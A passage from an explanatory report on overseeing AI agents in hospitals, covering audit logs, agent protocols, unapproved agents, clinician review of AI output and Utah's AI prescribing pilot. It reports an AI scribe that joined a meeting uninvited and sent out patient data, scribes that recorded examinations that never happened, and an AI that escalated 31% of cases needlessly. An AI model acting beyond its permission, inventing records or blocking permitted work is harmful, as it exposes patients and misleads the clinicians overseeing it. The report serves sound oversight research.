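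The sequence also assumes that the agent acts through predefined tools. CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework* describes these tool calls as "bounded & auditable". It contrasts agents that use them with agents that control a screen by clicking and typing, which have a much broader range of actions, and with agents that write and run new code, which are the hardest to audit. Screen control is tempting for legacy systems, older software that still holds needed records but connects poorly with newer systems. However, a rule that blocks a request to "pause lisinopril" is much easier to write than a rule about a click at a certain place on a screen.

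### What the log must contain

Suppose that the patient's blood pressure rises dangerously the following week, and the hospital wants to know why lisinopril stopped. To reconstruct the event, an investigator would need:

- the agent's identity, the version of its model and instructions, and the person or department it acted for
- the patient, the task and the purpose of the access
- every record the agent read, with the date of the entry and the time of reading
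- every tool it called, the details it sent and the result
- every permission decision, including refusals, with the version of the rule
- the original draft and any edits
- the person who attested, the time and the information on their screen
- the final change to the record, and whether it reached the pharmacy

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls for logging a narrower set of details: the agent, the patient, the record, the time and the resulting action. *Accessed, never disclosed* adds the purpose and task. The dates of the record entries also matter, because they could show that the agent relied on an outdated dose.

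Logs should record what an agent reads in the EHR in as much detail as what it writes. According to the handbook's text, an agent's query should leave the same kind of entry as a clinician's, but the handbook's table lists only summary-level logs for reading. The text's standard is better, because unnecessary reading may leave no trace anywhere else.

US hospitals have a legal reason to keep such logs. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, predates AI agents by decades, but *Caging the Agents* (2026) argues that its requirements for access and audit controls apply to them. The paper also reports that the agent auditing the others in its fleet needed elevated privileges, including permission to configure the audit logs, which made it the most valuable target for an attacker. Ordinary scanning software may be a safer choice, or a hospital could give the scanning and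 the repairs to separate systems.

### How agents reach tools and each other

Many developers now connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A hospital's MCP server lists tools, such as "search laboratory results" or "propose an order". The agent sends a structured message that names a tool and gives the details, and the server returns a structured result. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* explains that MCP can sit on top of FHIR, so that a tool call becomes a FHIR search or a proposed change.

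A companion protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets agents find each other and share work. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes what it can do. An agent preparing for a visit could detect an overdue blood test, find the scheduling agent through its card and hand over the booking.

Neither protocol specifies what an agent may do in a particular hospital. The government guide says standards for identity, authorization and delegation are still evolving. According to AAIF, the foundation that hosts MCP, the protocol's maintainers planned a revision for July 2026 in which every request identifies the program that sent it. This should make logs easier to follow, but the hospital still has to decide what each program may read. *Why Trust Your Agent?* recommends enforcing those decisions on the MCP server as well as in the application, because restrictions set only on the agent's side are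 easier to bypass.

CHAI's July guide is meant to add what health care needs beyond the two protocols. A record of the patient's consent and a label stating the purpose of use would travel with the data through every tool call and handoff. But the label, like a prompt, works only if the receiving agent obeys it, so the server that releases the data should check the label too.

The guide also requires an authenticated person to attest to an agent's output before it enters the EHR. Taken literally, this would cover every appointment a scheduling agent books there, which would remove most of the reason for having the agent. A hospital will probably want to apply the rule only to clinical entries and rely on the agent's scope to limit the others.

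Finally, CHAI proposes marking which data the agent added or changed. Without the mark, another agent might read the entry months later and mistake it for a doctor's finding. These proposals rest mainly on the judgment of people who build and use agents because data on real-world outcomes are scarce, as CHAI acknowledges in its *Methodology for T&E Framework Development*.

### The uninvited note-taker in Ontario

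On September 23, 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital met online to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a transcription tool the hospital had never approved, joined without notice, recorded the meeting, and then emailed a summary and access to the transcript. The physicians had discussed seven inpatients, and the transcript included names, diagnoses and treatments.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) reports that a physician who had left a hospital in June 2023 was still on a meeting invitation, under a personal email address that hospital policy did not allow. In September 2024 the physician installed Otter.ai, an AI scribe, on a personal device. The tool found the meeting link in the physician's calendar and joined the meeting, although the physician did not attend.

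The hospital asked all 65 people on the list to delete the email. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but the physician did not respond. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have made that request itself.

Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* describes the tool as the physician's AI agent. The tool acted in several pieces of software, but it may only have followed a fixed routine. Either way, the breach required no hacking, because the invitation still worked 15 months after the reason for it had ended.

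The hospital blocked AI note-takers on its own network, but this would probably not have stopped a tool running from a former employee's personal account. The commissioner's office recommended checking that departing staff immediately lose all access, including to calendar invitations, and using a virtual lobby where the host admits each participant by hand. The lobby applies the same principle as denying an agent any action that no rule allows.

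### Agents that nobody approved

Imprivata's survey suggests that unapproved AI is widespread. Vanson Bourne, a research firm, questioned 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy for the report *The Agentic AI Trust Gap*. According to *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026), 72% said that staff deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". That answer could refer to a single unapproved chatbot. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* applies the figure to agents alone, although the question also covered AI tools.

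The survey's method is also hard to judge because, as Brinsa notes, the report omits the dates, recruitment, response rate, any weighting and the questionnaire. Imprivata also has a commercial interest, since it launched a product for managing agents' identities six months earlier (Imprivata, 2026).

Surprisingly, leaders reported unapproved tools at 73% of organizations where a chief AI officer oversees AI strategy, compared with 54% where a chief information officer does and 44% where a chief information security officer does. Specialist AI leaders may find more of the tools that were already there. Organizations that use a lot of AI may also be more likely to appoint a chief AI officer.

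Another vendor, the security company Semperis, surveyed 1,100 IT and security professionals in several industries. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports that about 66% of those in health care said their organizations registered, authenticated and authorized AI identities, but only 27% were confident that they could fully recover if an agent exposed an administrator's credentials.

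CHAI's example of a health system with about three times as many agents as approved uses is more persuasive in one respect, because the health system counted its agents. But this is one health system, and one approved use might legitimately involve several agents, so the excess is not an exact count of unapproved agents.

### Registers, owners and expiry dates

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes a central register for finding and controlling AI agents. Each entry would name an accountable owner and define the agent's capabilities and clinical scope. Every agent would have an expiry date, and retiring it would automatically revoke its credentials but preserve its logs. The hospital would also track "orphans", agents that keep running without an active owner or approval.

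They also set targets for progress. At the second of their four levels of maturity, at least 80% of agents have a named owner, and the median time to revoke credentials after an agent retires or its scope changes is at most 14 days. At the top level, the targets are 99% and 48 hours. Fourteen days seems far too long for an agent with write access to medication orders.

Nobody appears to have tested the full scheme in a hospital. Prakash and colleagues simulated it for six months in three imaginary organizations with 150, 400 and 800 beds, with 1,000 runs for each organization under each of four approaches to governance. Their scheme reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. That result mostly follows from their assumptions about how often problems occur and how well each approach detects them. They assumed that their own scheme detects 78% to 92% of problems and that a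 generic risk framework detects 25% to 50%. Even with these assumptions, only about a fifth of the simulated organizations using the scheme reached the second level within six months, and most of the benefit disappeared when adoption stalled.

A hospital could run a simpler test on real data by comparing its register with the list of applications authorized to connect to its EHR. It would then have to assign an owner to any agent missing from the register or revoke that agent's access. The comparison would miss agents that use clinicians' logins, so the hospital would first have to move those agents to their own accounts.

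## How clinicians approve an agent's work and how many errors they catch

How many mistakes a doctor catches before attesting to an agent's draft depends on how much of the agent's work the doctor can see, how much time the doctor has to review it, and how people respond to advice that is usually right. Results vary widely between experiments, from physicians who rejected nearly all wrong advice to radiologists who accepted most of it.

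### Forms of human review

Besides prior review, retrospective review and escalation, a hospital can have a person approve an agent's whole plan or watch the agent live, and it can combine these arrangements.

| Form | What the person sees | When they can still prevent harm | Time it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of each action | One proposed action and the records behind it | Before the action takes effect | High, and it grows with every action |
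| Approval of a whole plan | The steps the agent intends to take, without their results | Before the first step | One review per case |
| Live monitoring | The agent's work as it happens | During the task, if the person reacts fast enough | One person for as long as the agent works |
| Retrospective review of everything | Finished actions, sometimes with their results | Only by correcting an action early | Almost as high as prior review, but it can wait for a quiet hour |
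| Retrospective review of a sample | A small share of finished actions | Mostly too late for the patient, but in time to prevent repeats | Low |
| Escalation only | Cases that trigger a rule | Before the action in those cases, and never in the others | Lowest, unless the rule triggers often |

Approving a whole plan is quicker than approving each step, but the doctor then approves later steps before seeing the results of earlier ones. For example, a doctor might approve a plan to check the lisinopril patient's tests, renew the prescription and book a visit, and the agent might then find the potassium of 5.9. The plan therefore needs to state when the agent must stop and ask for a new decision.

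The sample of notes that clinicians evaluate can be quite small. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 visit notes and formally evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. Such evaluations can show how often a type of error occurs, so that the hospital can fix its cause, but they don't catch errors in the notes that nobody evaluated. A hospital should draw the sample at random, since staff who choose the notes themselves may pick ones that already looked odd.

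Escalation fails when nothing about the case looks unusual. It would not have caught the halved lisinopril dose that never reached the clinic's chart.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes services that already use some of these arrangements. At K Health, a virtual clinic, a chatbot interviews the patient, and a physician reviews any prescription before the clinic issues it. Alan Health, a telehealth company, assigns each conversation with its chat agent Mo to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and sends those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

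### What it takes to review everything

Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital's agents take 1,000 actions a day and get 2% of them wrong. If reviewers catch 70% of those 20 errors, they miss 6 a day, or more than 2,000 a year. At 30 seconds per action, the reviews take 8 hours and 20 minutes a day, which is about one person's full working day.

Thirty seconds per review is optimistic for anything complicated. Northwestern's radiologists take 45 seconds per X-ray report, so 1,000 reports would take 12.5 hours. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, summarizes simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, 1,000 notes would take 75 hours.

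The hospital could instead check a random sample of 50 actions, which takes 25 minutes at 30 seconds each. But on average the sample would contain only one of the 20 wrong actions, and nobody would check the other 19.

The 70% is the most uncertain of these numbers, and a hospital can't work it out from its approval records. If a doctor rejects 20 of 1,000 actions, perhaps 20 were wrong and the doctor caught them all, or 40 were wrong and the doctor caught half. Utah's prescribing pilots measure how often physicians and the software agree, which has a similar limitation because both can be wrong about the same case.

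### Google's study of a supervised diagnostic agent

Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested prior review with a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for diagnostic conversations. This version could interview a patient but could not give individualized medical advice, which they defined as a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient's care. A separate AI agent checked every reply for such advice and could revise the reply up to three times. The system then wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A primary care physician read the note and message alongside the full transcript, edited them, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model from around the start of 2025.

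Actors played the patients in 60 scripted cases by text chat. They played each case three times, once each with the AI, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers, 20 physicians and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, also had to withhold advice. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the work without knowing who or what had conducted the interview. Nineteen other physicians then rated the results.

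| Share of cases | AI | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer gave no individualized advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI rater | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
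| Raters judged the overall result favorably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The AI did better than both human groups on most measures, but the physicians' review added little. Their edits improved the AI's list of possible diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The raters thought that reviewers had edited the patient message inappropriately in 43.3% of cases.

The reviewers did consistently correct details that the AI had made up, and they often added advice to seek more urgent care, which a rating of the diagnosis would not capture. They had no special training for the task. Good drafts are also easier to make worse, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the result could partly be regression toward the mean. Still, the study does not support the idea that an experienced physician reliably improves an AI's diagnosis by reviewing it.

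Review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but the reviewers found it demanding, partly because the AI's notes were much longer than the human ones. The human interviewers worked in an unfamiliar way, by text and unable to tell patients what they thought, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they perform in a clinic. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

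*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested a version of AMIE with real patients, 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. It ran on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time AMIE could tell patients about possible diagnoses before a physician had approved them, so safety depended on live monitoring. A physician watched every conversation by screen share and was instructed to stop it if there was a risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, or if the patient asked. Right afterward, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

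The physicians never had to stop a conversation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Neither the patients nor their own physicians saw AMIE's plans, which were similar in overall quality to the physicians' plans but less practical and more expensive.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and it excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. It also could not measure how reliably the supervisors would have noticed danger, because nothing triggered a stop. A clinic that has a physician watch every conversation will save little of its physicians' time.

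### Whether physicians notice wrong advice

To measure how many errors people catch, researchers often plant them. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, though no AI was involved. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

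*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

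The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. On the leading diagnosis alone, they scored 90.5% and 76.1%. These averages include the three cases where both groups got good advice. If the altered cases account for the whole gap, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

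The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how the physicians would have done alone. The model's age matters less than in most studies, because the researchers chose the errors. A newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be just as hard or harder to notice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports on mistakes that an AI made by itself. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with the answer and sources from CORA, an agent that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model from 2025. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

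When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time, close to the 70% in the illustration above. Physicians who thought none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign source quality at random, so the second group may simply have faced more confusing questions. Even so, a citation that seems relevant appears to make a wrong answer much more persuasive.

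*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found far less harm in a randomized trial in which pathologists assessed lung samples with and without an AI model built for that purpose. They did worse with the AI in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists had few chances to be misled. Twelve of the 32 cases met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, or about one for every ten wrong predictions.

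Pathologists may have resisted most of the wrong predictions because they could examine the sample themselves. A doctor who reviews an agent's proposal often sees only the records that the agent selected. The trials also planted errors in 30% to 50% of the later or altered cases. A reviewer in the illustration would see 49 correct actions for every wrong one, and after a long run of correct actions might pay less attention than the physicians in these trials did.

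### Drafted messages and visit notes

Reviewing drafts is more like the everyday supervision of an agent than solving diagnostic puzzles. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Patient Messaging Systems* describes a study in which physicians could have sent 58% of GPT-4's replies to patients without editing, while another 7% would have been unsafe to send unedited. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may do better.

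Clinicians often discard or edit the replies that AI drafts to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health care professionals in New York City through EHR logs and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to messages that needed none, and 80% of the messages got no response even though each had a draft to review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies and reports that clinicians in real clinics nearly always edited the drafts they sent and did not consistently save time. Researchers at Dartmouth analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a drafted reply than writing one themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes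 Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

Clinicians use few of the drafts and edit them heavily, which suggests that many read them critically. This doesn't show how many errors they miss, which can only be measured by planting errors in the drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites one such study, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

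*One note in three* (2026), a companion study to the one by Fox and colleagues, tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medications. Two of the scribes documented physical examinations in telephone consultations, where none was possible. The failure rate was 24.8% when invented identities and dates were excluded, which a connection to the patient's record would have prevented.

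Human review can remove most errors of this kind. In *For the record*, it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Physicians did much worse in the diagnostic trials, possibly because a clinician who attended the visit can check the note against memory. The on-call doctor who reviews a proposal to pause lisinopril may never have met the patient.

Hospitals could have a second AI check notes instead of a clinician, but it may miss omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of AI checker on notes from which they had removed a fact. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the checkers scored 0.50 to 0.63 at telling the incomplete note from the complete one, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered. They did better when they listed every fact in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The two best methods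 flagged 24.6% and 36.9% of the incomplete notes, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of complete ones. A clinician could use these flags as a prompt to recheck a note, but shouldn't assume that an unflagged note is complete.

### The BMJ's case against "clinician in the loop"

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that human review shifts responsibility for AI's safety from developers to doctors and can't be relied on to protect patients. They say it assumes clinicians can reliably detect the errors of complex systems while caring for patients, often with little time or attention to spare.

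In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document the reasons and reassure the patient. If the AI was right, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable.

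Overriding the AI takes more work and carries more personal risk than accepting it. A doctor could therefore give in to a warning they still believe is wrong, and a training course on automation bias would do little to change that.

For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants expected to delegate actions to agents but not responsibility for them. They also thought automation would redistribute work instead of removing it, because somebody would have to monitor the agent, verify its output and deal with exceptions. Much of what they described concerned tools not yet in use, so the interviews can't show how large the extra burden will be.

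The evidence supports the BMJ article's claim that review is not a failsafe, but it doesn't support dropping review. The dermatologists rejected most of CORA's wrong answers, and reviewers removed most of the serious errors from dictated notes. Hospitals also can't drop review where the law requires a clinician to decide. The article's argument is strongest against a vendor or hospital that uses the doctor's signature as a reason not to fix the software or limit what it does.

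### Making review more effective

Better displays are one obvious remedy. Mache and colleagues' participants thought that meaningful human control depends on conditions the organization has to provide, and visibility is surely among them. Before approving a pause in lisinopril, the on-call doctor would need to see:

- the potassium result and earlier ones, with their dates
- any comment from the laboratory about a damaged sample
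- both medication lists, with the disagreements marked
- what the agent searched for and failed to find
- what the agent will do next if the doctor approves, and how to stop it

An explanation written by the AI is less dependable than source material, because it may be as wrong as the recommendation. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the harm. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations themselves contained errors. Together with Chanda and colleagues' finding about citations, these results suggest that a hospital should test whether a display helps clinicians reject wrong advice, not only whether they like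 it.

Some experimental evidence supports showing clinicians how uncertain an AI's recommendations are. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. As in the Pakistani trial, three of six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on accuracy ratings by three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

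The traffic light may work less well on real mistakes than on errors planted by researchers, which models may find easier to spot. Different models can share a misconception, and the light would then stay green. The trial also tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's, and that a second clinician settle any disagreement. A check is most useful when the clinician and the AI make different mistakes, but either can repeat the other's mistakes after seeing its answer. In 58 cases from a trial that the paper cites, a model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% when it answered first. Physicians in the CORA study judged first and still abandoned right answers,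 so the practice doesn't fully solve the problem. It also means doing the work twice, which makes sense for a difficult diagnosis but would make an agent that renews routine prescriptions pointless.

Almost every remedy requires time. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and changed only an estimated 8.3% of the content. They reported no significant time savings because they still had to verify everything. The pilot is tiny, but a hospital that expects careful review should probably schedule time for it and limit how many approvals one person handles in an hour. Otherwise staff will fit reviews in between patients, and the 30 seconds in the illustration could easily become five.

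In a survey of 202 US health care professionals, 77% said that training for AI tools was unavailable, limited or inconsistent, according to TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness*. The survey was conducted between February and April 2026 for Philips, which sells medical technology. While 93% of respondents considered it essential to keep a human in the loop, 63% said they urgently needed support in checking the accuracy of AI recommendations, and 52% in understanding legal liability.

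The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommends teaching clinicians when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene. It compares the arrival of these tools to that of autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s, which turned pilots into supervisors and at first led to missed warnings, excessive trust and lost manual skills. Aviation reduced these problems through research and redesign as well as training. Training alone may not achieve much, given how the physicians in Pakistan performed after 20 hours of it.

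The remaining option is to review fewer actions more carefully. Amoei and colleagues propose reviewing cases when certain triggers appear, instead of checking a fixed share. The triggers include unsupported citations in the AI's output, answers that change when the model runs again, and patient conditions that are rare, atypical or urgent.

In the illustrative example, reviewing 1,000 actions for 30 seconds each takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. In the same time, reviewers could spend five minutes on each of 100 actions flagged by the triggers. If the longer review catches 90% of errors instead of 70%, the hospital catches more errors overall only if the flagged actions include at least 16 of the day's 20 wrong ones. If they include 10, reviewers catch 9 errors, compared with 14 from the quick review of everything. To estimate how many wrong actions the triggers miss, the hospital has to keep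 checking a random sample of unflagged actions.

Amoei and colleagues also want hospitals to measure, before adopting a tool, how often it fails on the same cases as their own clinicians. They give a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, so clinicians would catch fewer of the AI's errors than if the errors were unrelated. They propose rejecting a tool if the overlap is more than, for example, 1.2 times what chance would produce.

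This test needs a great many cases. The researchers calculated that a clinician and an AI whose errors were unrelated would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Experts would have to establish the right answer in each case. Few hospitals could do that alone, so most would have to pool their cases or limit the tool to a narrower group of patients.

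## Utah's prescribing pilots and the staged reduction of physician review

Utah is testing whether AI can prescribe safely while physicians check less and less of its work. Physicians approve every prescription at first, then check each one after it goes to the pharmacy, and finally check only a sample. The startup Doctronic began the first pilot, for prescription renewals, in December 2025. In October 2026 the state approved software that can start a treatment.

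### How Utah suspends a rule

Normally only licensed people may prescribe in Utah. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement must specify the limits on use, the safeguards, what the company must tell consumers and what it must report. The office must audit the company regularly and may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. A first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office can grant up to two 12-month extensions. The state cannot waive federal law, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

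The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The division agreed not to treat renewals by Doctronic's software as unlicensed practice. It also relaxed several telehealth rules, so the software does not have to create a medical record that the patient can obtain.

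Under another waiver, the division will not discipline a physician for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the software decided, as long as the physician does not deal directly with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this waiver. Patients can still sue the company or the physician. But the state has given up one of its usual ways of holding a prescriber responsible, so having a physician's name on the prescription protects patients less than it appears to.

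### What Doctronic's software may do

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including lisinopril, statins, asthma inhalers, birth control pills, antidepressants and blood thinners. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The list also excludes injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

A patient who needs more lisinopril would go through these steps:

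1. The patient creates an account, and an outside service verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and pharmacy records, for a newer prescription. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it hands the case to a physician.
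4. The software asks why the patient takes the drug, how well it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, and then either recommends the renewal or escalates the case. It must escalate if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the patient may be having a complication.
6. The renewal goes to the pharmacy with a label that identifies it as AI-generated. A pharmacist with doubts can send it to a Doctronic physician.

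The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

The third step would catch some cases like the halved lisinopril dose that never reached the clinic's chart. If the cardiologist sent the pharmacy a new prescription, Surescripts should show it. If the cardiologist instead told the patient to cut the tablets in half, the old prescription would still look current, and only the patient's answers could reveal the change.

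Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent care visits, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. It also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions, since urgent care clinicians mostly deal with new complaints rather than whether a long-term drug still suits the patient. One of the founders, Adam Oskowitz, nonetheless called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

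### Three phases of review

Under the original agreement, a Utah-licensed physician reviewed every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians would review every renewal after it went to the pharmacy. They would then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Under the signed agreement, physicians review prescriptions for the first 250 patients overall. Becker's Hospital Review incorrectly reported in January that they would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The state has since changed the terms so that each group of medicines moves to Phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the AI office's approval.

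The new rule is much safer for less common drugs. Under the old one, nearly all of the first 250 patients could have been taking statins and blood pressure pills, and physicians would then have stopped reviewing prescriptions in advance for every drug, including blood thinners. If the new groups match the nine drug classes in the agreement, physicians will have reviewed at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance by the time the last group moves to the next stage.

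The agreement lists performance measures for the first phase, such as the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no minimum for any of them. A company could therefore complete its 250 cases without anyone having decided beforehand what would count as failure.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes the results the state released after five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

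Out of every 100 requests, physicians would have accepted about 66 renewals and asked for more information on 6. They would have agreed with 19 escalations and found 9 unnecessary. The 6 cases matter most for safety because, in Phase 2, those renewals would go to the pharmacy before a physician could ask for the missing test.

Over five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended and about 85% of all its decisions. The second figure rises to only about 94% even if every escalation counts as correct, on the grounds that a needless referral is safe. Some reports put agreement at 97%, which does not follow from these percentages and may reflect a different period or a looser definition of agreement. The 91% figure is therefore the better measure of how often physicians accepted a proposed renewal.

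The percentages came without the number of cases, which makes them hard to interpret. The total may have been small, since the pilot was still in Phase 1 in late April and that phase was meant to cover only 250 patients. If there were exactly 250 cases, the software would have recommended renewal in about 180, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%.

The reviewers probably worked for Doctronic. The agreement requires them to hold a Utah license but not to be independent of the company, and it calls for Doctronic to report observations by its "in-house licensed physicians". Their task was difficult because their employer's product could act with less supervision if they agreed with it often enough. In *Healthcare AI*, slides prepared for the medical board, Utah officials reported that an independent evaluation had begun and that a third party would validate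 Doctronic's data.

According to the same slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that much of the 9% could reflect ordinary differences between doctors. But the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the reviewers would miss it too.

An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that tried to break the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards greatly reduced the danger to typical users. The office did not yet have robust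 evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and convenience for some pharmacists.

### What a few hundred cases can show

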